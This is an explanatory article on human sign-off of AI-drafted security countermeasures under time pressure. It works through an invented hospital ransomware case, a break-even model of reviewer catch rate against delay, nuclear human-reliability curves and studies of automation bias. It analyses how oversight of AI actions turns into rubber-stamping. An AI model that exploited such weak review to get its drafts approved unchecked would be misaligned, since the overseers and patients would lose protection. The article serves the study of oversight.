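# Human approval of new AI-drafted countermeasures within minutes

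## What the reviewer is asked to decide, and in how much time

In human approval of AI-drafted countermeasures, an AI writes a response to an emergency in a computer system, and a person decides whether it takes effect. A countermeasure is any action that stops or limits an attack or failure in progress, such as patching software, adding a firewall rule or isolating part of a network. Engineers used to write countermeasures themselves, often long before they needed them. AI systems can now write one during the emergency, fast enough that writing is no longer the slow step. The result is a novel countermeasure, meaning one that no person examined before the emergency. It remains a draft until the reviewer, the person who must approve, reject or hold it, approves it. The reviewer's recorded approval is called the sign-off.

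It is an open question whether a reviewer with a few minutes can judge an AI-drafted countermeasure well enough for the sign-off to mean something. No experiment found so far has tested working engineers reviewing an unfamiliar one under a time limit during an attack. The evidence is mostly indirect. Decision theory, laboratory studies of other hurried tasks, records of people who approve machine actions all day, and reports on real incidents each apply only in part.

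### An invented attack on a hospital group

Suppose five hospitals share a network. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, ransomware (malicious software that locks files and demands payment for their release) starts to spread from a computer in one of them through the Windows file-sharing service. An AI system that monitors the network detects the pattern and drafts a countermeasure in two parts. The first part would block file-sharing traffic between the hospitals by adding a rule to the firewall (the device that passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules). The second is a configuration change that would switch off an old version of the file-sharing service on every server.

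The draft then goes to a verifier, software that uses proof, tests or simulation to check a draft against a written specification of what it must and must not do. Under the hospital group's four-line specification, the draft must block the traffic that the malware uses, keep patient records reachable from every ward, keep the emergency department's phones working, and allow an engineer to undo the change within five minutes. The verifier reports a pass. The duty engineer, alone on shift, receives the draft, the verifier's result and a request to approve within ten minutes.

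The engineer doesn't know that the scanners at two of the hospitals send their images to radiologists at a third through the old file-sharing service. The specification doesn't mention scanners, so the pass is correct even though the draft would cut the radiologists off from those images.

In October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). A month later, the University Hospital of Guadeloupe postponed surgeries, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper, according to Antoniuk's *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (2026).

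### Where the ten minutes go

The reviewer's time is limited by how fast attackers move. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports the security company's figures for "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and the move to other systems on the network. The average for financially motivated attackers in 2025 was 29 minutes. Detection, drafting and verification use up part of that, and ten minutes is a fair guess at what remains for review in an average case. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. An intruder that fast reaches a second system before anyone has opened the draft, so approval can only limit further spread.

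Nobody has measured how a reviewer would spend the ten minutes. A plausible division looks like this:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Learning what is happening | 3 |
| Reading the draft | 2 |
| Checking the draft | 2 |
| Consulting someone | 2 |
| Deciding and recording the decision | 1 |

Three minutes to learn what is happening is, if anything, too short. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an experiment with an AI assistant for people who investigate security alerts, participants took 187 seconds on average to classify an alert as an attack or a false alarm when they worked alone, and 142 or 183 seconds in two set-ups with the assistant. They had half an hour of practice first and only had to label the alert, whereas the duty engineer has to work out what an alert means for five hospitals.

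The two minutes for consultation are useful only if somebody answers. When the WannaCry ransomware struck England's National Health Service in May 2017, many local organisations could not email the national bodies because the malware had infected them or they had shut down their email as a precaution. Staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS England's emergency team received its first notification at 1:06 pm, and that the decision for NHS England to lead the response came at 6:45 pm. A national plan existed, but nobody had tested it locally. A single hospital group with a named person on call should respond faster, though perhaps not within two minutes at that hour.

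That leaves two minutes for the check. In that time the engineer might compare the new rule with the neighbouring rules in the firewall's list, or look up which machines used the old service in the past day. There probably isn't time to do both, and there isn't time to test the rule on a copy of the network. The check is also the step most likely to be cut short. If the alert takes five minutes to understand, the engineer has to take the extra time from another step, and can skip the check without leaving any trace in the record. Skipping the phone call instead would double the time for the check, but the engineer would not consult the one colleague who might remember the scanners.

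### Three questions under one signature

A single approval can combine the answers to three separate questions: whether the threat is real, whether the drafted countermeasure would stop it, and what else the countermeasure would do.

A burst of file-sharing traffic on a Sunday night could be ransomware, or it could be the weekly backup. Beginners, at least, find it hard to tell the two apart. *EduSOC* (2026) describes a simulation in which students worked alongside AI responders in a security operations centre, the unit that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Of the 50 students who left comments, 30 wrote about interpreting evidence and 15 about time pressure and the volume of alerts. Many had found it harder than they expected to separate genuine incidents from false ones. These are students' impressions, so we can't infer much from them about how often an experienced engineer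 would get it wrong.

Even if the attack is real, the draft may not stop it. The hospital group's rule blocks traffic between hospitals, so it does not protect the other computers in the first infected hospital, and it protects none at all if the malware has a second route. The infected National Health Service organisations all ran Windows systems that were unpatched or no longer supported, but five months after the attack the National Audit Office reported that proper management of their internet-facing firewalls would have protected them whether or not their systems were patched. A reviewer has to make the same kind of judgement while still partly guessing the malware's route.

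Side effects are the hardest of the three to see from the screen. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Of these, 34 had infections that locked staff out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption without reporting infection. Some of the 46 had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust, while others had shut down systems or isolated devices on their own initiative because central advice had not arrived in time. Trusts with infected or isolated equipment told the auditors of MRI results that could not reach clinicians elsewhere in the same hospital. A fair part of the disruption therefore came from defensive measures. This doesn't prove the shutdowns were wrong, because some of those trusts might otherwise have been infected and locked out of devices too, and NHS organisations reported no harm to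 patients.

The verifier's pass is no evidence that the attack is real. It is evidence that the draft would work, provided the specification describes the malware's traffic correctly, and it covers side effects only as far as the people who wrote the specification anticipated them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and read them correctly. The engineer's screen is full of cues about the attack, but the cue about the scanners is in an equipment inventory or a radiographer's memory, so the engineer won't find it by studying the screen.

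### Why a novel draft is harder than a list

Many organisations keep a list of prepared responses, such as "Cut hospital one off from the other four". Someone has already reviewed and tested each response without time pressure, and written down what stopped working. An engineer handling an incident at two in the morning only has to choose the response that fits the situation. If an AI has just drafted the response, the engineer has to decide whether it fits, check it, and work out what it would disrupt, all in the same ten minutes.

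AI drafts are wanted because prepared lists can fit an incident poorly. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes incident response as choosing a sequence of actions that restores a network as fast as possible, based on partial evidence such as logs and alerts. The actions (redirecting traffic, patching, changing access rules) have to suit the particular incident. Cutting off a whole hospital, for example, may be a poor fit when the attack uses one service. But the better a draft fits an attack, the less likely it is that anyone has studied that draft before.

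A two-line change to a firewall may take far more reading than its length suggests. *Firewalls*, Karlstad University's account of research by Artem Voronkov, says that adding or deleting a rule is difficult because the effect depends on the order of the list. Many firewalls read from the top and apply the first rule that matches. A new rule that blocks traffic does nothing at line 300 if line 40 already allows that traffic, and at line 1 it overrides any exception made for scanners further down. The reviewer may therefore have to check the draft against the existing list, which in a large organisation can run to thousands of lines.

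*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues more generally that a person using a narrow tool need only check whether its output makes sense in a context they know, not how the tool works. A general-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so checking it properly means redoing the analysis, which takes the time and expertise the system was supposed to free up. If this were always true, approval in ten minutes would be hopeless, but the argument seems too strong here. An engineer who could never have composed the countermeasure in ten minutes can still ask which machines used the old service yesterday, and would find the scanners that way. Checking can take much less work than composing, but the engineer has to think of the right question, and an unfamiliar draft gives little help with that.

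### Approve, reject or hold

A draft counts as sound here if the hospitals are better off with it than without it, and as harmful otherwise. A rule that does nothing counts as harmful, because staff who believe they have contained the attack stop looking for it. The reviewer can approve or reject either kind of draft, which gives four outcomes, or choose a third option and hold it.

| | Sound draft | Harmful draft |
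|---|---|---|
| Approve | The attack slows or stops | The countermeasure adds its own damage, or gives false comfort |
| Reject | The attack spreads for want of a remedy | The hospitals avoid that damage but still face the attack |
| Hold | The remedy arrives late | The reviewer gains time to find the fault |

Two rates summarise how a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer rejects, and the wrong-rejection rate is the share of sound drafts rejected. An engineer who rejects 15 of 20 harmful drafts and 10 of 200 sound ones has a catch rate of 75 per cent and a wrong-rejection rate of 5 per cent. Either rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that catching more true cases typically means more false alarms,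 and that the two errors often differ in seriousness. In a hospital, either error can be the more serious one, depending on what the malware has reached and what the draft would switch off.

Holding may mean asking the AI for a narrower rule, calling radiology, or cutting off the first hospital for 15 minutes while somebody investigates. The malware keeps spreading in the meantime, so a hold that lasts until all five hospitals are infected has the same effect as a rejection.

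### How a sign-off loses its meaning

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An engineer might never consider the scanners because no warning appeared, or might follow the machine's advice and approve a countermeasure even though a nurse has just rung to ask whether the scanners will be affected. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds both patterns in research on older automated systems and cites an experiment with 2,784 people on AI-assisted annotation. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Annotation is very different from defending a network under attack, but a reviewer with two minutes cannot spare extra effort. The strength of the bias also seems to vary with the task,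 the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a figure measured in one setting can't simply be applied to another.

A passing test result can encourage this bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who assumed code was correct once it passed its tests.

Alarm fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings or requests after many have turned out not to matter. If the monitoring system has woken the engineer on six nights this month over a backup job, the engineer reads the seventh alert less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same decline in people who supervise AI agents and must keep approving prompts for the work to continue.

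A rubber stamp is a sign-off that the reviewer would have given whether or not the draft was sound. Rubber stamps are hard to spot because identifying one requires knowing what the reviewer would have done with a different draft. If the scanners had used some other service, the engineer who checked and the engineer who only saw the word "pass" would both have approved, and rightly, and their records would look identical. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes that a person can be a required step in a decision and still provide no meaningful oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every single decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. A crisis that produces thirty drafts will create that pressure, though one that produces a single draft may not.

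### Why anyone wants a person there

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons, besides legal requirements, for putting a person in an automated decision. The two that matter most here are correcting the system and making someone answerable for the result. Correction covers both plain mistakes and decisions that would be right in most places but are wrong in this one.

People catch some of the errors that automated systems make. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made with no human involvement were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the error rate was much lower but still dreadful, at 44 per cent. This was not a controlled experiment, and the reviewers were not working in the middle of an attack.

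People also supply context that the machine lacks. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available when the physician knows that the patient refuses them. Knowledge of the scanners is the same sort of context, which favours a reviewer who knows the hospitals over one who knows only firewalls.

Making someone answerable can get in the way of correcting mistakes, because a signature identifies a person to hold responsible even if that person had no time to check anything. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the display showing which station had the steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody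 who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and a duty engineer with two minutes to check a draft is close to that position.

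## Theory: when a hurried review is worth the delay

Review stops some harmful drafts, but it also stops some sound ones and delays every draft. Simple arithmetic can show how good a reviewer has to be before the delay is worth it.

### The break-even condition

When a draft has passed the verifier, the system can either apply it at once or hold it until a reviewer has decided. Which of these two policies is better depends on six quantities. The values in the table are invented, and the losses and benefits share one arbitrary unit.

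| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of passed drafts that are harmful | 5% |
| d | Catch rate | 14% or 60% |
| f | Wrong-rejection rate | 5% |
| H | Loss avoided by stopping a harmful draft | 100 |
| B | Benefit lost by rejecting a sound draft | 10 |
| W | Average cost of waiting for the review | 1 |

A passed draft is harmful with probability p, and the reviewer then catches it with probability d, so review saves p × d × H per draft on average. The draft is sound with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then wrongly rejects it with probability f, which costs (1 − p) × f × B on average. The wait costs a further W. Review therefore pays when

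p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × B + W

A hold counts as extra waiting if it ends in approval, and as a rejection if it doesn't. A review that approves everything incurs W every time and brings no benefit.

The 5 per cent comes from a second calculation, also with invented numbers. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are harmful. The verifier passes 20 per cent of the harmful drafts, which is 40, and 95 per cent of the 800 sound ones, which is 760. The reviewer then sees 800 drafts, of which 40, or 5 per cent, are harmful.

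With these values, the right-hand side of the condition, the expected loss from review, is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 + 1, or 1.475. A reviewer with a catch rate of 14 per cent, about what records of everyday approvals suggest, prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.14 × 100, or 0.7. Review then causes about twice as much loss as it prevents. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60 per cent prevents a loss of 3.0, which makes review clearly worthwhile. The break-even catch rate is 29.5 per cent.

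The better the verifier, the less likely a human review is to be worth the delay. Without a verifier, 20 per cent of the drafts would be harmful, and even a reviewer who caught only 14 per cent of those would prevent 2.8 units of harm per draft, while the delay would cause 1.4. If the verifier passed only 5 per cent of harmful drafts instead of 20, the reviewer would see 10 harmful drafts among 770. Catching all ten would prevent about 1.3 units of harm per draft, less than the roughly 1.5 caused by the delay.

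The result is just as sensitive to H and B. The 14 per cent reviewer becomes worthwhile once H passes about 211, and a few disasters can push the average that high. If one in a hundred harmful drafts causes a loss of 20,000 and the rest cause a loss of 100 each, the average is 299. An estimate of H based only on ordinary incidents would be too low. A higher B makes review less worthwhile. If rejecting a sound draft does as much harm as approving a harmful one (B = 100), wrong rejections alone cause an average loss of 4.75 per draft. Even with a perfect catch rate, review then prevents a loss of only 5.0 per draft and causes one of 5.75. A tested fallback lowers B, because an engineer who rejects the draft can still choose a countermeasure from the prepared list.

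The condition does not account for an organisation wanting someone to be answerable for the result. An organisation might accept a small average loss to have this accountability, but it should do so knowingly.

### A faster attack

W is the value most directly tied to the speed of the attack. At W = 1, waiting costs about a tenth of what a sound draft is worth. With the other values unchanged, the break-even catch rate moves like this:

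| Cost of waiting (W) | Catch rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 29.5% |
| 3 | 69.5% |
| 5 | None, since even a perfect catch rate loses |

The same 14 per cent reviewer is barely worth having in a slow incident and clearly makes things worse in a fast one. If the malware spreads so quickly that a sound draft is worthless by the time anyone approves it, W is about 9.5, and no reviewer can make up for that.

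The condition doesn't cover another possible policy, applying the draft at once and reviewing it afterwards. If the five-minute undo in the hospital group's specification would limit the damage from a harmful draft to 20, the 60 per cent reviewer saves only 0.6 by stopping it beforehand, and reviewing afterwards looks better. But the undo limits the damage only if somebody notices it and it can be reversed. An engineer can restore the link to the scanners in minutes, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose brain haemorrhage a radiologist didn't see in time.

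### When the reviewer and the verifier miss the same drafts

In the condition, d is the catch rate among drafts that the verifier has already passed. A trial that used all kinds of harmful drafts, including ones the verifier would reject, would often overestimate d.

Suppose 160 of the 200 harmful drafts have plain faults, such as a rule that leaves the malware's traffic open, and the other 40 have hidden faults, such as cutting off scanners that the specification omits. Working alone, the reviewer would catch 70 per cent of the plain faults and 20 per cent of the hidden ones, which is 120 of the 200, or 60 per cent. If the verifier first stops every plain fault and passes every hidden one, the reviewer catches only 8 of the 40 that remain, or 20 per cent. Review is then no longer worth the delay, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

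Safety analysts call this kind of link "dependence". Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) define two events as independent if the probability of one is the same whether or not the other has happened. They grade dependence in five levels, from zero to complete. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes positive dependence, in which one error makes the next more likely.

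A reviewer and a verifier can be dependent because both work from the same specification or because the reviewer relies on the AI's own account of what the draft does. Time pressure can add to this dependence. In one of the NRC's examples, stress creates dependence when operators start to defer to a supervisor on decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. A hurried engineer may similarly defer to a verifier's "pass" result.

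In *Human Error Probability Estimation for Process Risk Assessment*, Nespoli and Ditali consider control rooms in process plants, where a shift manager backs up the operator. They argue that a manager who followed the same rules as the operator would be useless as a second check, because both would make the same mistakes. They therefore assume that the manager reasons from expertise instead. A hospital group would have to make sure that its reviewers actually do this.

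The arrangement could be worth a lot. A second reviewer, perhaps someone from radiology with a little network training, might catch only 20 per cent of plain faults but 70 per cent of hidden ones. This person would catch 30 per cent of all 200 harmful drafts, half the engineer's rate. Among the harmful drafts that the verifier passes, they would catch 70 per cent, and review would save 3.5 per draft.

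### What more minutes buy

People usually judge more accurately when they take longer, up to a point, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The common explanation is that people take in evidence piece by piece, some of it misleading, and decide once it seems strong enough. A deadline makes them decide on less evidence. If every minute brought a new, equally useful clue, a reviewer's ability to tell harmful drafts from sound ones would grow with the square root of time, so doubling that ability would take four times as long. The improvement is smaller when the reviewer is only rereading the same screen.

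Longer reviews therefore raise both d and W. In the next invented example, the catch rate rises with review length while f stays at 5 per cent. Each minute of waiting adds a loss of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on how fast the attack spreads. The last three columns give the net benefit of review per draft.

| Minutes of review | Catch rate | Slow attack (0.1) | Faster (0.2) | Fastest (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
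| 2 | 14% | 0.025 | −0.175 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.775 | 0.275 | −0.225 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.525 | 0.525 | −0.475 |
| 20 | 70% | 1.025 | −0.975 | −2.975 |

Ten minutes is still the best of the four review lengths when the harm from waiting doubles, but when it triples, all four do more harm than good. Each of the first five minutes then prevents 0.35 in losses and adds 0.3 through delay, and the difference never adds up to the 0.475 lost to wrong rejections. Shortening the review in response to a faster attack therefore doesn't make it worthwhile here. This result depends a good deal on the shape of the curve, and a reviewer who learned more in the first two minutes would change it.

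Nuclear safety analysts have tried to draw such curves. A time-reliability curve gives the probability that operators still haven't diagnosed a fault after a given number of minutes. In an NRC method that uses curves from simulator data, diagnosis means realising that there is a problem and deciding on the correct action. The most widely used approach historically is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from the handbook that the NRC numbers NUREG/CR-1278. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published it first as a draft for comment. Nespoli and Ditali applied THERP to a pressurised vessel in a process plant and arrived at these values, which count help from other crew members and the shift manager:

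| Minutes available | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | About 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

The probability of failure falls fiftyfold between five minutes and twenty. If anything like this held for cyberattacks, a few minutes more or less would determine whether the engineer understood the situation at all. The same times probably don't apply directly to cyberattacks, though, because diagnosing a plant is a different job from working out what an attack is doing.

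The values are also uncertain. When Nespoli and Ditali used a second estimation method on the same tasks, they got 0.77 for five minutes, and either 0.16 or 0.3 for ten minutes, depending on the task. *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed THERP for the NRC, found that a few of its error probabilities have some basis in data and the rest are its developers' expert judgement. It also criticised the use of a single diagnosis curve for all conditions. In THERP's favour, the NRC's training slides rate it at least as well validated as any other technique of its kind.

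The operators that Nespoli and Ditali assume are also better prepared than the duty engineer. They are trained, have an exhaustive manual, and respond to faults that someone has already thought about. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC derived from THERP, suggests how much the manual matters. It starts from a 1 per cent chance of a failed diagnosis and raises that to 50 per cent when no procedure is available. The increase comes from a multiplier that analysts apply and is not a measured rate, but a novel countermeasure is close to the case of having no procedure.

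Most importantly, the curves concern a different mistake. Nespoli and Ditali count only omissions, where the operator fails to do the right thing in time. Approving a harmful draft is an error of commission, a wrong action, and the NRC warns in its slides that time-reliability methods don't discover such errors. An engineer can correctly diagnose ransomware within ten minutes and still approve a draft that cuts off the scanners. At best, the curve indicates how often a reviewer would understand the emergency well enough to begin judging the draft.

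### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can raise the catch rate simply by rejecting more drafts of every kind. Signal detection theory separates this tendency to reject from skill at finding errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in an AI's output. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. The paper provides a framework for studying oversight but doesn't give a catch rate.

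The theory gives a rule for how suspicious a reviewer should be. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. A reviewer should reject a draft when the evidence is more than (1 − p) × B / (p × H) times as likely to come from a harmful draft as from a sound one. With the invented values, this threshold is 0.4 before the verifier runs and 1.9 after the draft passes.

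A reviewer should demand more evidence of harm before rejecting a draft that the verifier has passed. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that people who work with an automatic classifier do best with a separate threshold for each of its verdicts. Some leniency after a pass is therefore sensible. It becomes automation bias when the reviewer gives the pass more weight than it warrants, or stops examining the draft. Earlier research described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that people often make the opposite error, shifting their threshold in the direction of the machine's verdict but by less than they should. That research used detection tasks with a simple yes-or-no aid, so the results may have little bearing on a reviewer who faces a complicated draft and a deadline.

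The theory is most useful for explaining why a weak reviewer can't improve matters by being stricter. In the usual model, the evidence from sound and harmful drafts forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who catches 14 per cent of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones has little ability to tell them apart. If this reviewer became strict enough to catch 50 per cent of harmful drafts, the wrong-rejection rate would rise to about 29 per cent, and review would lose money even if waiting were free. With the best possible threshold, the reviewer saves about 0.24 per draft, but waiting costs 1.

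Two recent papers complicate the choice of threshold. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person who is less accurate than the AI gets more answers right by leaning towards acceptance. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, whereas in the invented example a harmful approval counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people require, including experts, while their overall accuracy stays the same. Reviewers using two different screens could therefore be equally accurate but make quite different mistakes.

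The signal-detection view predicts that reviewers will be worse at telling harmful novel drafts from safe ones (lower sensitivity) when the signs of harm are unfamiliar or missing from the screen. More suspicion would lead them to reject more harmful drafts but also more safe ones. Better evidence, such as a list of the machines that used the old file-sharing service yesterday, would help them tell the two apart.

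### Attention and recognition

In a 2010 review of research on automation, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias through attention. A person with several tasks moves attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, the person learns that it was safe to do so and checks even less next time. Someone may also look at the relevant information without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

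On this account, the duty engineer's catch rate depends heavily on what else is happening. When phones are ringing and wards are reporting locked computers, a draft that the verifier has passed appears to be the one thing under control. Extra minutes would help only if the engineer spent them on the draft. The catch rate should be lowest when the verifier is nearly always right, because the engineer then has the least reason to keep checking. Inattention may be less of a problem when a single strange draft arrives in an otherwise quiet week, since novelty can attract notice.

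Gary Klein's account of expert decisions gives more reason for hope about fast decisions. The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, which brought to mind what to expect and what to do, and then imagined carrying out that action to see whether it would work. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant ordered a crew out of a burning house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for what it appeared to be. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant hadn't known was there.

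An experienced engineer might sense in the same way that something is wrong with a draft. But Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later agreed that such intuition deserves trust only when people have practiced with feedback in an environment regular enough to learn from. Few engineers have been through many ransomware attacks, and fewer still have learned what would have happened if they had approved a countermeasure they rejected.

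The attack and the draft may also differ in familiarity. An engineer may recognise the ransomware, think of the fix that worked last time, and judge the AI's draft by how closely it resembles that fix. Klein's account suggests that the engineer could then reject a sound draft because it looks odd, or approve a harmful one because it looks familiar. The hospital group's draft is harmful but looks familiar, since blocking file-sharing traffic is a standard response to malware that spreads that way. The engineer could still catch the problem by imagining the draft's consequences, but only if they know how the scanners send their images.

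### What the theories leave open

The accounts imply different remedies for the same miss. If the engineer overlooked the scanners because the phone kept ringing, somebody else should answer the phone. If the draft looked too much like an old fix, a reviewer from radiology might do better. Neither change helps much if the reviewer has no information that would reveal the scanners. All three causes could contribute on the same night, and theory gives no way to determine how much each contributed.

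Theory also cannot supply the values for the condition. The share of harmful drafts among those that pass the verifier will change with each new version of the AI or the verifier, and an organisation has to measure the reviewer's catch rate in trials on drafts that the verifier passed. Twenty harmful test drafts would usually be enough to tell a reviewer who catches 14 per cent from one who catches 60 per cent. Near the break-even point of 29.5 per cent, the organisation would need roughly 320 harmful test drafts to estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points.

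## Experiments on time pressure and machine advice

The closest evidence to a measured catch rate comes from laboratory studies in which people receive advice from a machine and have little time to use it. Most of these studies measure reliance, or how closely people's decisions follow the advice. Greater reliance is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so the results for wrong advice are the most useful here.

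### Early studies of flying and missile planning

Researchers first compared people who had a machine's help with people who didn't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation* reports a similar comparison, in which the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error. The worse performance with a computer therefore seems to have come from the events that the aid missed or got wrong.

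Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked 64 engineering students to choose from a printed table which cruise missile in flight to redirect to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of three candidates and once without it. The ranking made the students faster. It made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain then decided to leave the ranking out of their next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

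Fellow students timed these decisions with a stopwatch, but nobody varied the deadline. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues did so in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They gave 16 people, mostly MIT students, five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. Participants could ask the computer for a plan at any time. Its plans always obeyed the basic constraints, such as the right warhead for the mission, but were usually not the best available.

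The odds of calling on the computer more often were about twice as high in the hurried scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Overall performance did not change significantly. The hurried scenario also required two plans instead of one, so the extra work may explain some of the increase.

Several participants said afterwards that they realised too late that they should have asked for the computer's plan when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best score in the hurried scenario went to someone who took the computer's plan and then changed two of the missile assignments. An organisation hopes for roughly this when it asks an engineer to review a draft. But the participant already knew the missiles and missions from the first three and a half minutes, and the computer's plan couldn't break the basic constraints.

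### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave 28 experts a task from their own work. Most had over 15 years' experience, and 25 were pathologists. Each expert looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

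The experts first judged the images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system. It was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on many of the others. The table gives the experts' average error in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
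|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI's estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. The time limit made them significantly less accurate only when they worked alone.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for cases in which the AI had done harm. One kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI, the expert changed their estimate to the AI's side of the threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of the judgements with AI, and 19 of them occurred under the time limit and 19 without it.

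The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 judgements, including many in which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People often give different numbers when they estimate the same image twice, and the experts did not repeat any images without the AI.

The even split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with so few cases, a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

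Time pressure did seem to make the errors larger. Among the 38 overturned judgements, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the time limit and 27.8 with it. But the errors varied widely within each group of 19, and the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so it could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues reported the difference descriptively and did not test it for significance.

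Better evidence comes from a measure called the weight of advice, which gives the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the AI's estimate is 60 per cent, and the pathologist settles on 40. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The score is negative if the person moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matches the first estimate.

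Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1 and matches the original formula whenever the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. But the variant ignores direction. If the pathologist lowered the estimate from 20 to 10 per cent in response to the AI, the original formula would give −0.25, but the variant gives 0.17, which looks like slight reliance.

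By this measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Neither figure is unreasonable in itself, since averaging two equally good and independent estimates gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The increase is small. In the pathologist example, giving the AI a weight of 0.48 would produce a final estimate of 39.2 per cent, and a weight of 0.54 would produce 41.6 per cent. Both are on the wrong side of the line if the true figure is 20. This may be why hurried experts made larger errors without crossing the line more often, although a shift of two or three points is too small to explain a difference of eight.

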